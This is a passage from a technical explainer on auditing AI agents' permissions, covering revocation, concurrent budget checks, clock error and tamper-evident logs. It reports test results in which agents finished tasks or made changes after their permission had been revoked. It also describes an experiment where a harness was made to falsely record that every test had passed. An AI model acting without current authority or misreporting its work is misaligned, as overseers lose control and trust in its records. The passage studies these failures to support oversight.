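| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some requests.

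The column without a signal partly reflects the test's design, because the agents couldn't have discovered some of the changes. But 14 of the 36 changes were visible through the ordinary tools, and GPT still completed 8 of those tasks without authority and Gemma 13. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12.

Notices worked much better, but they can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, before any notice could reach it. To judge what an agent knew, an investigator therefore needs to know whether the model received the notice before it issued the request, not just when the notice was sent.

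In a separate test, agents fixed bugs in a software library and published the result to a production repository. After each agent had read the approval, the owner revoked permission to publish without telling the agent. GPT, Fable and Sonnet each did the task four times, using a service that checked the state of the repository but not whether the agent still had permission. All 12 writes to production went through despite the revocation, as expected without a permission check, and all the code passed its tests.

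When the service also checked the grant at the moment of publication, it blocked every write whose grant had been revoked. In 11 of 12 runs, the agent then published to a staging area, which its instructions named as the approved fallback, and in the other run it stopped. None of the agents had looked up the grant's current status before first trying to publish to production.

A successful result is therefore poor evidence that an agent had permission. Santos-Grueiro found the same problem in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. After a late revocation, four of the five models made an unauthorised change in every run. The benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

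### Two correct checks can overspend together

A check can be correct and up to date and still lead to a breach. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent nine of its ten budget credits for the day. Two agents each ask to transfer one credit, from different accounts. Both checks read a total of nine and allow the transfer, so the team ends up spending 11.

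The two transfers conflict because they share a budget, but an ordinary database may not detect this because they change different accounts. Peng and Wu require that all the actions can be put in a single order, where any action that finished before another began comes earlier and each allowed action is within the rules just before it takes place. No such order exists here, because whichever transfer comes second would exceed the budget.

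In a heavier test, 256 requests competed for a shared budget. Methods that coordinated the check with the spending allowed exactly 50. An uncoordinated check allowed 79.4 on average, and the policy engine Cedar allowed 80.8 when it received the spending total as an ordinary input. Cedar allowed too many because the total had changed by the time the transfers took effect, not because its rules were at fault.

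Waiting for human approval lengthens the time between checking a budget and spending from it. If a manager takes an hour to approve a one-credit transfer, another agent may spend the last credit in the meantime, so the approval alone doesn't show that the credit was still available. The system can reserve the credit while the manager decides or check the budget again afterwards.

The team certainly overspent, but each check looks correct. One of the transfers exceeded the budget, and to identify it, an investigator needs to know the order in which the transfers reached the budget service. Their timestamps may be too close together to show this. A sequence number assigned by the budget service would show the order, but without one, the investigator may have to record the verdict on each transfer as "undetermined".

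### Stopping an agent does not end all its authority

Suppose that at 15:30 the payments agent gives three invoices to a sub-agent and schedules a payment for the next morning. At 16:00 the company revokes the agent's grant and shuts the agent down. The shutdown doesn't necessarily affect the sub-agent's work or the scheduled payment.

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* why the usual signs of a shutdown don't establish that all work has stopped. An acknowledged cancellation shows that a service accepted or attempted the request to cancel, but a task already in a queue may continue. When a process ends, only that program is known to have stopped. Revoking a token doesn't necessarily revoke other credentials created from it or stop work that a service has already accepted. The scheduled payment can still be pending after all three steps have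 succeeded.

Revoking everything the agent touched could also stop work the sub-agent does for the purchasing department under a separate grant. Zhu and Wang let the sub-agent continue a task only if the separate grant is sufficient by itself and the system records the switch. Otherwise, the sub-agent could keep using the revoked grant while appearing to work under the valid one.

Their protocol has four main steps:

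1. The permission ledger retires the old grant, so nobody can create new authority from it.
2. Each service that can carry out an action sets up a barrier, after which it refuses requests under the old grant.
3. Each service reports what it accepted before the barrier, what is still open, and which messages it sent or received.
4. A verifier compares the reports and accounts for every message that was in transit.

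The last step is necessary because two services can each report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them.

A service may accept a payment after the company retires the grant but before the service's barrier is in place. It must then issue a receipt showing the positions of the payment and the barrier in its own log. An investigator can tell from those positions which came first, without comparing clocks on different machines. Whether the payment was permitted depends on what "permitted" means, because the company had withdrawn the grant but the service was not yet enforcing the withdrawal.

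The verifier returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means the retired grant can no longer lead to a new action at any covered service, and the reports account for all earlier actions. "Not-Quiescent" means there is evidence of live work or a missing step. "Indeterminate" means the evidence is missing, outdated or contradictory. If a bank doesn't respond, the result stays Indeterminate, no matter how long the company waits or how often it retries.

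"Indeterminate" is close to the verdict "undetermined", but the certificate addresses a different question, whether the old grant could still cause actions after a shutdown. It doesn't establish whether an earlier payment was appropriate, and it can't reverse that payment.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 cases, and all gave the expected results. With cancellation alone, an action already scheduled went ahead in both cases. It also went ahead when the system retired the grant but set up no barrier. When the system retired the grant and set up a barrier, it blocked the action in both cases. A separate checker rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. But the test used simulated services, and a real bank would have to provide the barriers and reports before a company could get a positive result.

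### What to log for each situation

Tallam recommends keeping a record that lets a reviewer judge the whole task without rerunning it or looking up current permissions. The record needs the event log, the decision snapshots, and further details that depend on how the permission could have changed.

| Situation | What to record | What an investigator can establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long task | Start and end of the task, and the rule for when to check | Which moment's permission applied |
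| Copied limit or token | Version and time of the copy, the token's issue and expiry, and uses so far | How outdated the information could have been |
| Earlier approval | The exact action approved, the versions of the facts behind it, and the final check | Whether one approval covered the action |
| Notice of a change | Its position in the model's input relative to the request | Whether the agent could have taken it into account |
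| Shared budget | The total at the check, the total after spending, and a sequence number | Which payment exceeded the budget |
| Queue or sub-agent | The grant used, a message identifier, the outcome, and the position of any barrier | Whether a service accepted the work before or after it began enforcing a revocation |

The final check needs a separate log entry, even when it only repeats an earlier check. Santos-Grueiro ran tests in which the permission was valid at the first check but gone by the time of the write. A log containing only the first check would make the write look permitted.

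### What constant rechecking costs

The delay from an extra check is usually small. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the proposed monitor added an average of 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the authorisation step compared with a direct check. The complete process, with separate approval and resource services, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) reports a median of 7.17 milliseconds for a system that issues single-use permits and checks them again just before the action. These were small test systems, but as with logging, the delay hardly matters for a supplier payment.

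Offline tokens are faster to check, but *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) acknowledges that they are very hard or impossible to revoke. It suggests making tokens expire after about five minutes as a compromise. A payments agent could still lose a lot of money in that time.

Refused work is a more serious problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same record in Santos-Grueiro's test, only one in 16 attempts succeeded, because the first change made the other approvals outdated. In another test, the system refused changes because somebody had edited a field that the agent hadn't read. Approvals should therefore depend only on facts that matter. A new bank account number should invalidate a payment approval, but a corrected postcode probably shouldn't.

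Surapani and colleagues warn that people tire of frequent approval requests and choose broad "remember my approval" options, which leave the agent with more authority than before. Automatic checks avoid this problem, but they depend on the permission service being available. The company should decide in advance whether to stop payments or rely on an old copy of the permissions if the service fails.

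When the approval and payment systems are separate, the approval can change after the payment system reads it, even if that live check happens just before the commit point. Santos-Grueiro proposes a short-lived reservation that allows one exact action. The reservation can remain valid after the approval is revoked, so the company has to accept a short delay before revocations take effect or have the two systems commit together.

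It makes sense for the payments agent to read the limit directly from the database before each large payment and keep the five-minute copy for routine lookups. At 14:12:20, a direct reading would have returned £5,000 and blocked payment B, even though the treasurer's cut didn't start until 15:00. The supplier would have waited until somebody noticed the clerk's mistake. A delay is usually better than trying to recover a payment from the wrong person, but the company should let the treasurer release a blocked payment with a recorded, single-use approval.

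## Work out how far the timestamps can be trusted

The permission database recorded the clerk's entry at 14:12:00, and the gateway recorded payment B at 14:12:20, each using its own clock. If the database's clock was slow and the gateway's was fast, the agent may have paid before the clerk made the entry, while the database still showed £10,000. So an investigator needs to know how wrong each clock could have been that afternoon.

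### How two clocks come to disagree

A computer's clock drifts, so the computer regularly corrects it over the network, usually with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer asks a time server for the time and assumes the reply took half of the round trip. If the request takes 10 milliseconds and the reply takes 90, the computer assumes the reply took 50 and sets its clock 40 milliseconds slow.

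Clock drift causes larger errors when the corrections stop. Google assumes its own machines drift by at most 200 microseconds per second, according to lecture slides from Princeton University. At that rate, a gateway that lost contact with its time server could be 15 seconds out after about 21 hours.

Leap seconds cause a different kind of error. Timekeepers occasionally add one to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the world's reference time, to keep it in step with the Earth's rotation. Many computers count time as if every day had exactly 86,400 seconds, so they can't give a leap second an unambiguous timestamp, as Ladd and Dansarie (2026) note in *Roughtime*, a specification for a time protocol. Timekeepers last added a leap second at the end of 2016, but past ones still matter because GPS time does not include them and is 18 seconds ahead of UTC. A gateway that took its time from a GPS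 receiver without subtracting those 18 seconds would be wrong by almost the whole gap between the clerk's entry and payment B.

Time zones can cause even larger errors. Timestamps in UTC and British local time match on 3 March 2026 but differ by an hour starting on 29 March, when the UK's clocks went forward.

People also change clocks on purpose. A bitemporal table protects against backdated entries mainly by having the database set the recorded time itself. An administrator who controls the database's clock can get around this by setting the clock back, making an entry and restoring the clock. This may be visible in the log, because the backdated entry will come after one with a later timestamp. An honest correction to a fast clock leaves the same pattern, so the investigator also needs a record of who changed the clock and why.

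Outsiders can also shift a computer's clock. *NTP Extension with Khronos* (Rozen-Schiff, 2024) describes attacks that do this by interfering with the computer's NTP traffic or taking over the time servers. In a February 2026 conference talk, *Securing time with NTS*, Nijveld calls plain NTP "completely insecure".

### When the gap is long enough

Let the entry's timestamp be t₁ with a clock error bound of e₁, and the payment's timestamp be t₂ with a bound of e₂. The entry really happened somewhere between t₁ − e₁ and t₁ + e₁, and the payment between t₂ − e₂ and t₂ + e₂. The entry certainly came first only if its latest possible time is before the payment's earliest:

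t₁ + e₁ < t₂ − e₂, or equally t₂ − t₁ > e₁ + e₂

The timestamps establish which event came first only if the gap between them exceeds the sum of the two clocks' error bounds. Suppose the database's clock was within 10 seconds of true time and the gateway's within 15. The clerk made the entry between 14:11:50 and 14:12:10, and the agent paid between 14:12:05 and 14:12:35. These periods overlap by five seconds, so the timestamps don't establish the order.

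| Events compared | Gap | Sum of bounds | Which came first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway's refresh (14:10:00) and clerk's entry (14:12:00) | 120 seconds | 25 seconds | The refresh |
| Clerk's entry and payment B (14:12:20) | 20 seconds | 25 seconds | Undetermined |
| Clerk's entry and payment B, if each clock is within 1 second | 20 seconds | 2 seconds | The entry |
| Payment B and the corrected start of the cut (15:00:00) | 2,860 seconds | 15 seconds | Payment B |

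For an auditor who checks payment B against the limit on file, the verdict changes from "not permitted" to "undetermined". With error bounds of one second, it goes back to "not permitted". Clock error doesn't affect the other readings of "permitted", which depend on the treasurer's grant or the gateway's copy, because those gaps are much longer than the possible error.

The last row uses only the gateway's bound because 15:00:00 is a time the treasurer chose, not a clock reading. The same applies to expiry times. If a token expires at 14:12:00 and the gateway's clock is 15 seconds slow, the gateway accepts the token until 14:12:15.

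When comparing the times of two events on the same machine, most of the clock error cancels out, provided nothing reset the clock between them. Rounding can add to the error. If a system drops fractions of a second, "14:12:20" can mean any time from 14:12:20 until just before 14:12:21.

One order can be more likely than the other even when the verdict is "undetermined". For payment B to have come first, the two clocks must have been wrong in opposite directions by a combined total of more than 20 seconds, out of a possible 25. If the clocks were independent and every error within the bounds were equally likely, the chance of this would be about 2%. But treating every error as equally likely is shaky, because a clock that has lost its time server keeps drifting and may spend hours near its limit. An investigator can report the 2% alongside the verdict, but shouldn't replace the verdict with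 it without evidence of how the two clocks behaved.

### Ordering events without clocks

Leslie Lamport showed in 1978 that some events have a definite order regardless of what the clocks show. Event a "happened before" event b if both took place in the same process and a came first, or if a was the sending of a message and b was its receipt. If a happened before b and b happened before c, then a also happened before c. Lamport called two events concurrent if neither happened before the other.

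In the running case, the database sent the gateway a copy of the permissions, which the gateway then used to let payment B through. In the database's own sequence, the clerk's entry came after the copy was sent. Payment B and the clerk's entry therefore both came after the sending, but no message links them to each other, so they are concurrent in Lamport's sense. The relation does show that the gateway couldn't have learned of the entry from that copy, which is enough for a dispute with the gateway's supplier.

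Sequence numbers can sometimes show whether a permission change was logged before or after a payment. If the gateway reports its payments to the same log that holds permission changes, both events get a position in that log. But the payment's position shows when the report arrived, which may not be when the money left. The conclusions an investigator can draw from that position depend on whether the gateway writes to the log before or after releasing a payment.

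| Gateway logs the payment | Payment's record is before the entry | Payment's record is after the entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before releasing it | Undetermined | The entry came first |
| After releasing it | The payment came first | Undetermined |

If a gateway logs both the start and the release of each payment, the investigator can tell whether the clerk's entry came before or after the payment, unless the entry falls between the two records.

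A version token, such as the log position a gateway stores with its decision, also shows which permission changes the gateway had received, even if the clocks were wrong.

A plain counter doesn't show whether the event at "position 4" took place in the morning or the afternoon. Hybrid logical clocks, which Kulkarni, Demirbas and colleagues proposed in 2014, give each timestamp both a time, l, and a counter, c. Every message carries the sender's l and c.

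```
before a local event or sending a message:
    old = l
    l = max(old, machine's clock)
    c = c + 1 if l == old, otherwise 0

on receiving a message stamped (lm, cm):
    old = l
    l = max(old, lm, machine's clock)
    if l == old and l == lm:   c = max(c, cm) + 1
    else if l == old:          c = c + 1
    else if l == lm:           c = cm + 1
    else:                      c = 0
```

Suppose the database sends out a new limit at 14:12:00 and the gateway's clock reads 14:11:50 when the limit arrives. Ordinary timestamps would show the limit arriving ten seconds before it was sent. If the gateway uses hybrid timestamps, it stamps the arrival 14:12:00 with a higher counter, so the log shows the two events in the correct order.

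These timestamps still can't show which of two concurrent events happened first. If the database and the gateway exchanged no message between the clerk's entry and payment B, comparing their hybrid timestamps proves no more about the order than comparing their clocks. A clock that is far ahead also spreads its error, because every machine that receives a message with a later l than its own moves its l forward to match.

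### Google's TrueTime

Most systems return a single time with no estimate of its error. Google's Spanner database, which Wang, Saito and colleagues (2012) present in *Spanner*, uses a time service called TrueTime that returns an earliest and a latest possible time. Google guarantees that the true time lies between them.

Each Google data centre has time servers with GPS receivers or atomic clocks. According to the Princeton University slides, the uncertainty in a machine's clock is 1 millisecond just after it checks these servers and grows by 200 microseconds every second. By the next check, 30 seconds later, it has reached 7 milliseconds either way. A blog summary of the paper, also titled *Spanner* (2013), puts the usual limit at about 6 milliseconds. These figures describe the system in 2012.

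Spanner uses the interval to make its timestamps match the real order of transactions:

1. It gives the transaction a timestamp no earlier than the latest possible current time.
2. It waits until even the earliest possible current time is past that timestamp.
3. Only then does it let other users see the result.

A system can make sure that later transactions get later timestamps by waiting out its clock's uncertainty before it commits each transaction. If the clock could be off by 6 milliseconds either way, the wait is about 12 milliseconds. A payment gateway whose clock could be off by 15 seconds either way would have to wait 30 seconds each time, so the method suits only machines with accurate clocks.

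TrueTime's guarantee fails if a clock drifts faster than the system assumes. In a year of Google's data, bad processors were six times as likely as bad clocks, according to the Princeton slides. The guarantee also covers only transactions that go through Spanner, so it would not show whether a clerk's entry there came before or after a payment made by another company's gateway.

Even without atomic clocks, a company can copy the part of the design that is most useful to an investigator by writing the earliest and latest possible times into each log entry. Anyone reading the log later can then apply the interval rule without having to work out how accurate the clocks were at the time.

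### What a trusted timestamp shows

A trusted timestamp comes from an outside party. Under RFC 3161, a protocol the IETF published in 2001, a company sends a timestamping authority the hash of a document, but not the document itself. The authority adds the current time, signs the result and returns it as a token. Anyone with the document and the token can later confirm that the hashes match.

The token shows that the document existed by the stated time, but not when somebody created it. If the treasurer had obtained a token for the signed form at 14:05:00, the company could prove that the form existed before payment A. If a manager writes a form in June, backdates it to 3 March and gets a token for it, the token shows only that the form existed by June.

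A token also doesn't show that a document is the only version. A dishonest treasurer could get tokens for two forms at 14:05:00, one setting the limit at £5,000 and one at £10,000, and later produce whichever is more convenient.

A company can show that a record was made after a certain time by including in it something nobody could have known before then, such as a fresh signed response from a time server. If the record also has a trusted timestamp, it must have been made between the response and the timestamp.

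An RFC 3161 token can include its accuracy. Under the protocol's version of the interval rule, two tokens have a definite order only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens. EU law presumes that the times on "qualified" timestamps, which come from supervised providers, are accurate.

### Protecting the source of the time

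Getting a trusted timestamp for every tool call would be slow and expensive, so most entries in an agent's log will depend on the machine's own clock. Network Time Security (NTS) protects the NTP messages that set the clock by letting the computer check that each reply came from the right server and that nobody altered it on the way.

An attacker who controls part of the network can still hold back messages in one direction, which makes the computer misjudge the delay. Encryption can't prevent this, but the IETF's *Network Time Security for the Network Time Protocol* explains that the error can't exceed half the round trip. NTP software normally rejects a server if the total delay is more than one second, which caps the error at half a second. An attacker who did this to both the database and the gateway could make their clocks differ by one second, far too little to reverse a 20-second gap.

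The specification also warns against software that returns to plain NTP when the secure connection fails, since an attacker can cause that failure. A company that lists "NTS" in its security documents should be able to show that its machines were using it on the day in question.

Nijveld says NTS has seen very little adoption. One reason is that it lacks a good default source that anyone can use, like the public pools of plain NTP servers. *NTS extensions for enabling pools* (Venhoek, Nijveld and Schoolderman, 2026), a draft from July, proposes a way to share requests among many NTS servers.

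NTS doesn't help if the server itself gives the wrong time, a problem that Roughtime addresses. The client sends a random number, and the server returns a signed response that depends on that number and contains the time and a radius, the server's own error bound. Because nobody could have predicted the number, the server must have signed the response after the client chose it. A client can also chain its requests by basing each one on the previous server's response. If two servers in the chain give incompatible times, the client has signed evidence that at least one is wrong.

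Such evidence could be useful in a dispute, since an investigator can check the signatures long afterwards. But Roughtime counts in whole seconds, and it is still experimental. The IESG, which approves the IETF's standards, has approved the Roughtime specification for publication as an Experimental document, and at the end of March 2026 it was with the IETF's editors. Ladd and Dansarie say the protocol needs operational experience, including in maintaining lists of trusted servers.

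### Clock rules in finance

Stock markets have had to deal with these problems for longer than the builders of AI agents have, and regulators have set numerical limits. The EU's limits used to be in Delegated Regulation 2017/574, under the investment law MiFID II. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025), under the companion law MiFIR, replaced that regulation on 2 March 2026. The new regulation requires trading venues and their members to synchronise their clocks with UTC, and to remove any offset if they get the time from satellites.

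In the US, FINRA sets its limits relative to the atomic clock of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has separate limits for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central record of orders and trades in US shares and options. FINRA's *Synchronization of Member Business Clocks* sets the general rule for other records. The EU figures below come from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025).

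| Activity | Largest permitted error |
| --- | --- |
| EU trading venue that responds within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds |
| EU trading venue that takes longer | 1 millisecond |
| EU high-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds |
| EU voice trading, negotiated trades and quotes that need a human response | 1 second |
| US order events for the Consolidated Audit Trail | 50 milliseconds |
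| US manual order events and allocation times for the same system | 1 second |
| Other events that FINRA requires US brokers to record | 1 second |

The EU sets a separate limit for granularity, the smallest unit a timestamp shows. For high-frequency trading, the limit is now 0.1 microseconds. A January 2025 copy of the UK rules from the FCA, the country's financial regulator, still had the older figure of 1 microsecond. Extra digits don't make a clock more accurate, so an investigator who sees six decimal places in a log should still ask for the error bound.

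The EU's table for traders has no row for algorithms too slow to count as high-frequency, and an AI agent that takes a few seconds to decide on each trade could easily be one of them.

The EU regulation also requires venues and traders to identify the exact point at which a system applies a timestamp, and to show that this point stays the same. An order passes through several components, each of which could stamp it. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, states in *Consolidated Tape Provider (CTP)* (2026) that the timestamp that counts for one of the reporting deadlines is the moment when the venue registers the order in a way that fixes its place in the sequence. For payment B, the equivalent would be the moment when the gateway checked the limit or released the money, not when the agent's request arrived.

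A proper bound on clock error has to include the three sources covered by the 50-millisecond tolerance in FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-23*: the difference between NIST's clock and the time provider's, the transmission delay, and the drift of the firm's own clock. A company that measures only its own clock's drift will understate its error.

### How accurate an agent's records need to be

None of these limits applies to a company that pays its suppliers, so it has to choose its own, and the interval rule suggests how. If a payment's timestamp is within e₁ + e₂ of a revocation's, on either side, the payment may have come before or after the revocation. The uncertain period is therefore 2 × (e₁ + e₂) long, and multiplying it by the agent's payment rate gives the expected number of payments in doubt.

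| Clock error bounds | Uncertain period | In doubt at one payment a minute | In doubt at ten payments a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 and 10 seconds | 50 seconds | 0.8 | 500 |
| 1 second each | 4 seconds | 0.07 | 40 |
| 50 milliseconds each | 0.2 seconds | 0.003 | 2 |
| 1 millisecond each | 0.004 seconds | Almost none | 0.04 |

Timestamp accuracy to within one second is good enough for an agent that pays invoices at a human pace. Fifty milliseconds is a sensible target for faster agents, and well-run NTP can usually achieve it. If more precision is needed, having one service number the payments and permission changes in a single sequence is probably better than spending money on better clocks.

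Better clocks also can't improve a time that a person wrote down. The European Commission gives this as a reason for allowing voice trading a tolerance of a full second. People take time to agree a trade, and there is a delay before anyone records it, so a stricter limit wouldn't make the records more meaningful. The treasurer may have read 14:00:00 from a wristwatch or rounded it, so an investigator should allow for an error of several minutes.

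### What evidence of synchronisation to keep

FINRA's older specifications required brokers to synchronise their clocks every business day before the market opened and to check them at set intervals during the day (Federal Register, 2016). At the worst drift rate Google assumes, a clock can be 50 milliseconds out after about four minutes and a second out after 83 minutes, so one check each morning may not be enough.

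For each machine that stamps an agent's records, a company should keep:

- the time and result of every check, including the error found and the server used
- any loss of contact with the server, and any error above the company's limit
- every manual change to the clock, with the old time, the new time and the person responsible
- the time zone, and the point in the software that applies the timestamp

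It should keep these for as long as it keeps the permission log, since the timestamps are hard to defend without them.

Such records can settle the order of two events when wider error bounds leave it open. Suppose the 15-second bound for the gateway was only a cautious estimate, and its synchronisation log shows that a check at 09:00:00 on 3 March left the clock within 0.05 seconds of true time. Payment B came 18,740 seconds later. If the clock drifts by at most 200 microseconds a second and nobody changed it in between, the clock was at most 3.8 seconds out at payment B. Adding the database's 10 seconds gives 13.8, which is less than the 20-second gap, so the clerk's entry came first.

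## Test whether the records are complete and unaltered

A synchronisation log can show whether the clerk's entry or payment B came first only if the log is genuine, and every other record in the reconstruction must be genuine too. An administrator could have changed the £5,000 entry to £10,000, or the gateway could have failed to log a payment. Changing the entry would damage the log's integrity, which means that its entries are unchanged since the system wrote them. A missing payment would damage its completeness, which means that it contains everything it should. Cheap, well-tested tools can check integrity, but completeness is much harder to show.

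### What hash chains, signatures and checkpoints prove

A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. The software joins the previous entry's hash to the new entry and hashes the result:

h_i = SHA-256(h_{i−1} ‖ e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_{i−1} is the previous entry's hash, ‖ means joining the two end to end, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. The first entry uses a fixed starting value. With invented, shortened hashes, the log in the running case would look like this:

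| Position | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Limit of £10,000 granted | start | 7c1e |
| 2 | Payment A, £8,000 | 7c1e | 04ba |
| 3 | Limit cut to £5,000 | 04ba | e93d |
| 4 | Payment B, £7,000 | e93d | 51f8 |

If an administrator changes the amount in entry 3, its hash no longer matches e93d, the value stored in entry 4. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple program that recomputes the hashes from the start and reports the first mismatch.

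But the administrator can also recompute the hashes of entries 3 and 4, and the chain will then pass the check. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the rest of the chain is still valid. *BioFirewall* (2026), which presents a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, points out that a checker can't tell a shortened log from one that was always short.

Digital signatures make log entries harder to rewrite. The system signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that text. An administrator without the private key can't forge a replacement, but someone who has it can sign a false entry or a whole new log. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) argues that researchers should not hold the key that signs records of their own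 experiments. By the same reasoning, a company should not hold the key that signs its own agent's records.

An outside checkpoint protects the log against the company itself. At regular intervals, the company sends the latest hash and the number of entries to someone it doesn't control, such as its auditor. If the auditor received "4 entries, 51f8" at 14:15, the company can't change or delete any of those entries without contradicting the auditor's record. A trusted timestamp works less well if only the company keeps the token, because the company could throw it away.

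Entries made since the last checkpoint have no such protection. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tested a system that regularly signs checkpoints and found that up to several hundred events at a time were not yet covered by one. A company could also keep two chains and show them to different readers. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) notes that readers can discover this only by comparing their latest hashes or relying on an outside witness.

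A company that needs to prove one entry is in the log without disclosing the others can use a Merkle tree. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, which goes into the checkpoint. To prove that payment B is among 100,000 entries, the company discloses that entry and about 17 hashes. Beshane's prototype built and signed a tree of that size in 97 milliseconds and checked a proof in about 4 microseconds.

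Cost is therefore a poor reason to leave records unprotected, but *Auditable Agents* found that only two of the approaches it surveyed had tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

### An event never written leaves a perfect chain

These tools protect only the entries that reach the log. If the gateway pays a supplier without logging the payment, the chain is still unbroken, the signatures are still valid and the auditor's checkpoint still matches. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident recorder for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

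Zhao illustrates the problem with an experiment from *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of harnesses, the software that runs an agent and usually writes its record. The researchers added a hash chain to the record kept by Aider, a coding harness, then made Aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had not written, stating that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered whatever the harness wrote.

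Dai and colleagues also kept a log outside the harness, containing every request to the model, every reply, and every process the harness started. They compared this log with the harness's record, counting content found only in the outside log as an omission and content found only in the harness's record as an invention. The comparison found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions, and flagged none of 28 unaltered Aider records.

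This was an easy test because the researchers knew what they had falsified and used only one harness. In a harder test, they finalized the comparison rules before running three harnesses with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

It also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding harness, had left 37 of the model's 412 tool calls out of its records. It had refused nearly all of the omitted calls, usually because the model sent several at once, and it didn't record the refusals either. An investigator reading those records would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

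Careful reading doesn't make up for the lack of a second record. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had tampered with them. One model identified 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, identified 37% of the altered records.

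For payments, the bank keeps a separate record. An investigator should match the gateway's log to the bank statement in both directions, which also reveals payments that bypassed the gateway. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt with its own key. If the bank did this, nobody at the company could forge a receipt without the bank's key.

Often only one party records a permission change. In the running case, the treasurer's form can serve as a second record if the company stores the forms where database staff can't alter them. If the forms were numbered in sequence, a gap would show that one was missing.

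### Make the claim specific enough to check

Even good records can't settle a vague claim such as "our agent stays within its limits". Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy and its version
- the actions and the period it covers
- the records needed to settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict

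The auditor then gives one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show at least one violation, and supported if they show that every relevant action was captured and complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, the equivalent of "undetermined" for a single payment, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao applies this to the hypothetical case of the document agent that emailed a press address. The firm had stated that "a person approves every external email". The checkable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of the firm's policy, which requires an approved grant for each such email. The records to check it against are the agent's log, the authorisation server's grant log and the mail gateway's delivery log.

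| Evidence | What the records contain | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configuration only | The agent may email any domain, and an approval step is set up | March claim undecidable |
| Email tx-19 | The agent's log names a grant, the server logged a person's approval, and the gateway logged a matching delivery | This email met the policy |
| Email tx-23 | The gateway logged the delivery and the agent logged a chat confirmation, but a complete grant log has no matching grant | Violation, so the March claim is contradicted |
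| Email tx-31 | The agent's log names no grant, and the grant log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| A fourth email | The agent's signed log verifies with three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account, and the server has no grant for the extra one | Undecidable for this email |

In tx-19, different clocks recorded the approval and the delivery four seconds apart, so an investigator would also have to check the clocks' error bounds. The fourth email may be another violation, but a person could have sent it from the same account. To rule that out, an investigator would have needed the gateway to record which program sent the email.

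One bad email is enough to contradict the claim, but supporting it would require matching every delivery in March to a grant. The same applies to the payments company. It could claim that every payment from the agent's bank account in March was within the limit the treasurer had set, going by the start times on the signed forms. To support this, the company would have to check every payment on the bank statement, not just payments A and B.

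### When a missing grant proves something

The grant log has no grant for either tx-23 or tx-31, but only tx-23 counts as a violation, while tx-31 is "undecidable". Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, a person approved tx-31 and a storage migration later destroyed the entry. In the other, nobody approved it. The surviving records are identical, so any rule based only on those records must give the same verdict for both histories, and either "violation" or "no violation" would be wrong for one of them.

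A complete grant log rules out the first history, because the log would contain the grant. The log must be complete for the whole period in which someone could have issued a grant covering the action. For payment A, a complete log of the afternoon wouldn't be enough, since the £10,000 grant was issued at 09:00. A standing grant might be months old, in which case the log would have to be complete at least that far back.

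A recorded grant shows that an action was permitted only if no later cut or revocation is missing from the records. At 14:07:30 the permission log contained the £10,000 grant and no cut, although the treasurer had already signed one. The cut didn't start until 15:00, but an investigator couldn't have learned that from the log. A signed receipt for one decision has the same weakness. *CATP* (2026), which proposes such receipts for agents, states that they don't cover later entries or undisclosed logs.

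*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires a reconstruction to distinguish "this record is missing" from "no action occurred here". A company should therefore log its own logging failures, migrations and deletions, with the period each one affected. An investigator who finds no entries for a particular hour can then tell whether the log was working at the time.

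### Refuse to act without a record

Instead of looking for gaps afterwards, a system can refuse any action whose decision it can't record. Shaw measured how well this works in Oathpost, a control layer for agents that Shaw built. For each tool call, Oathpost takes these steps:

1. It checks the call against the policy and the current grants.
2. It adds the decision to a hash chain and waits until the database has saved it to disk.
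3. It sends the decision to the agent's software. If it couldn't save the decision, it sends an error instead.

On the strict setting, the agent's software treats an error as a refusal. Programmers call this failing closed.

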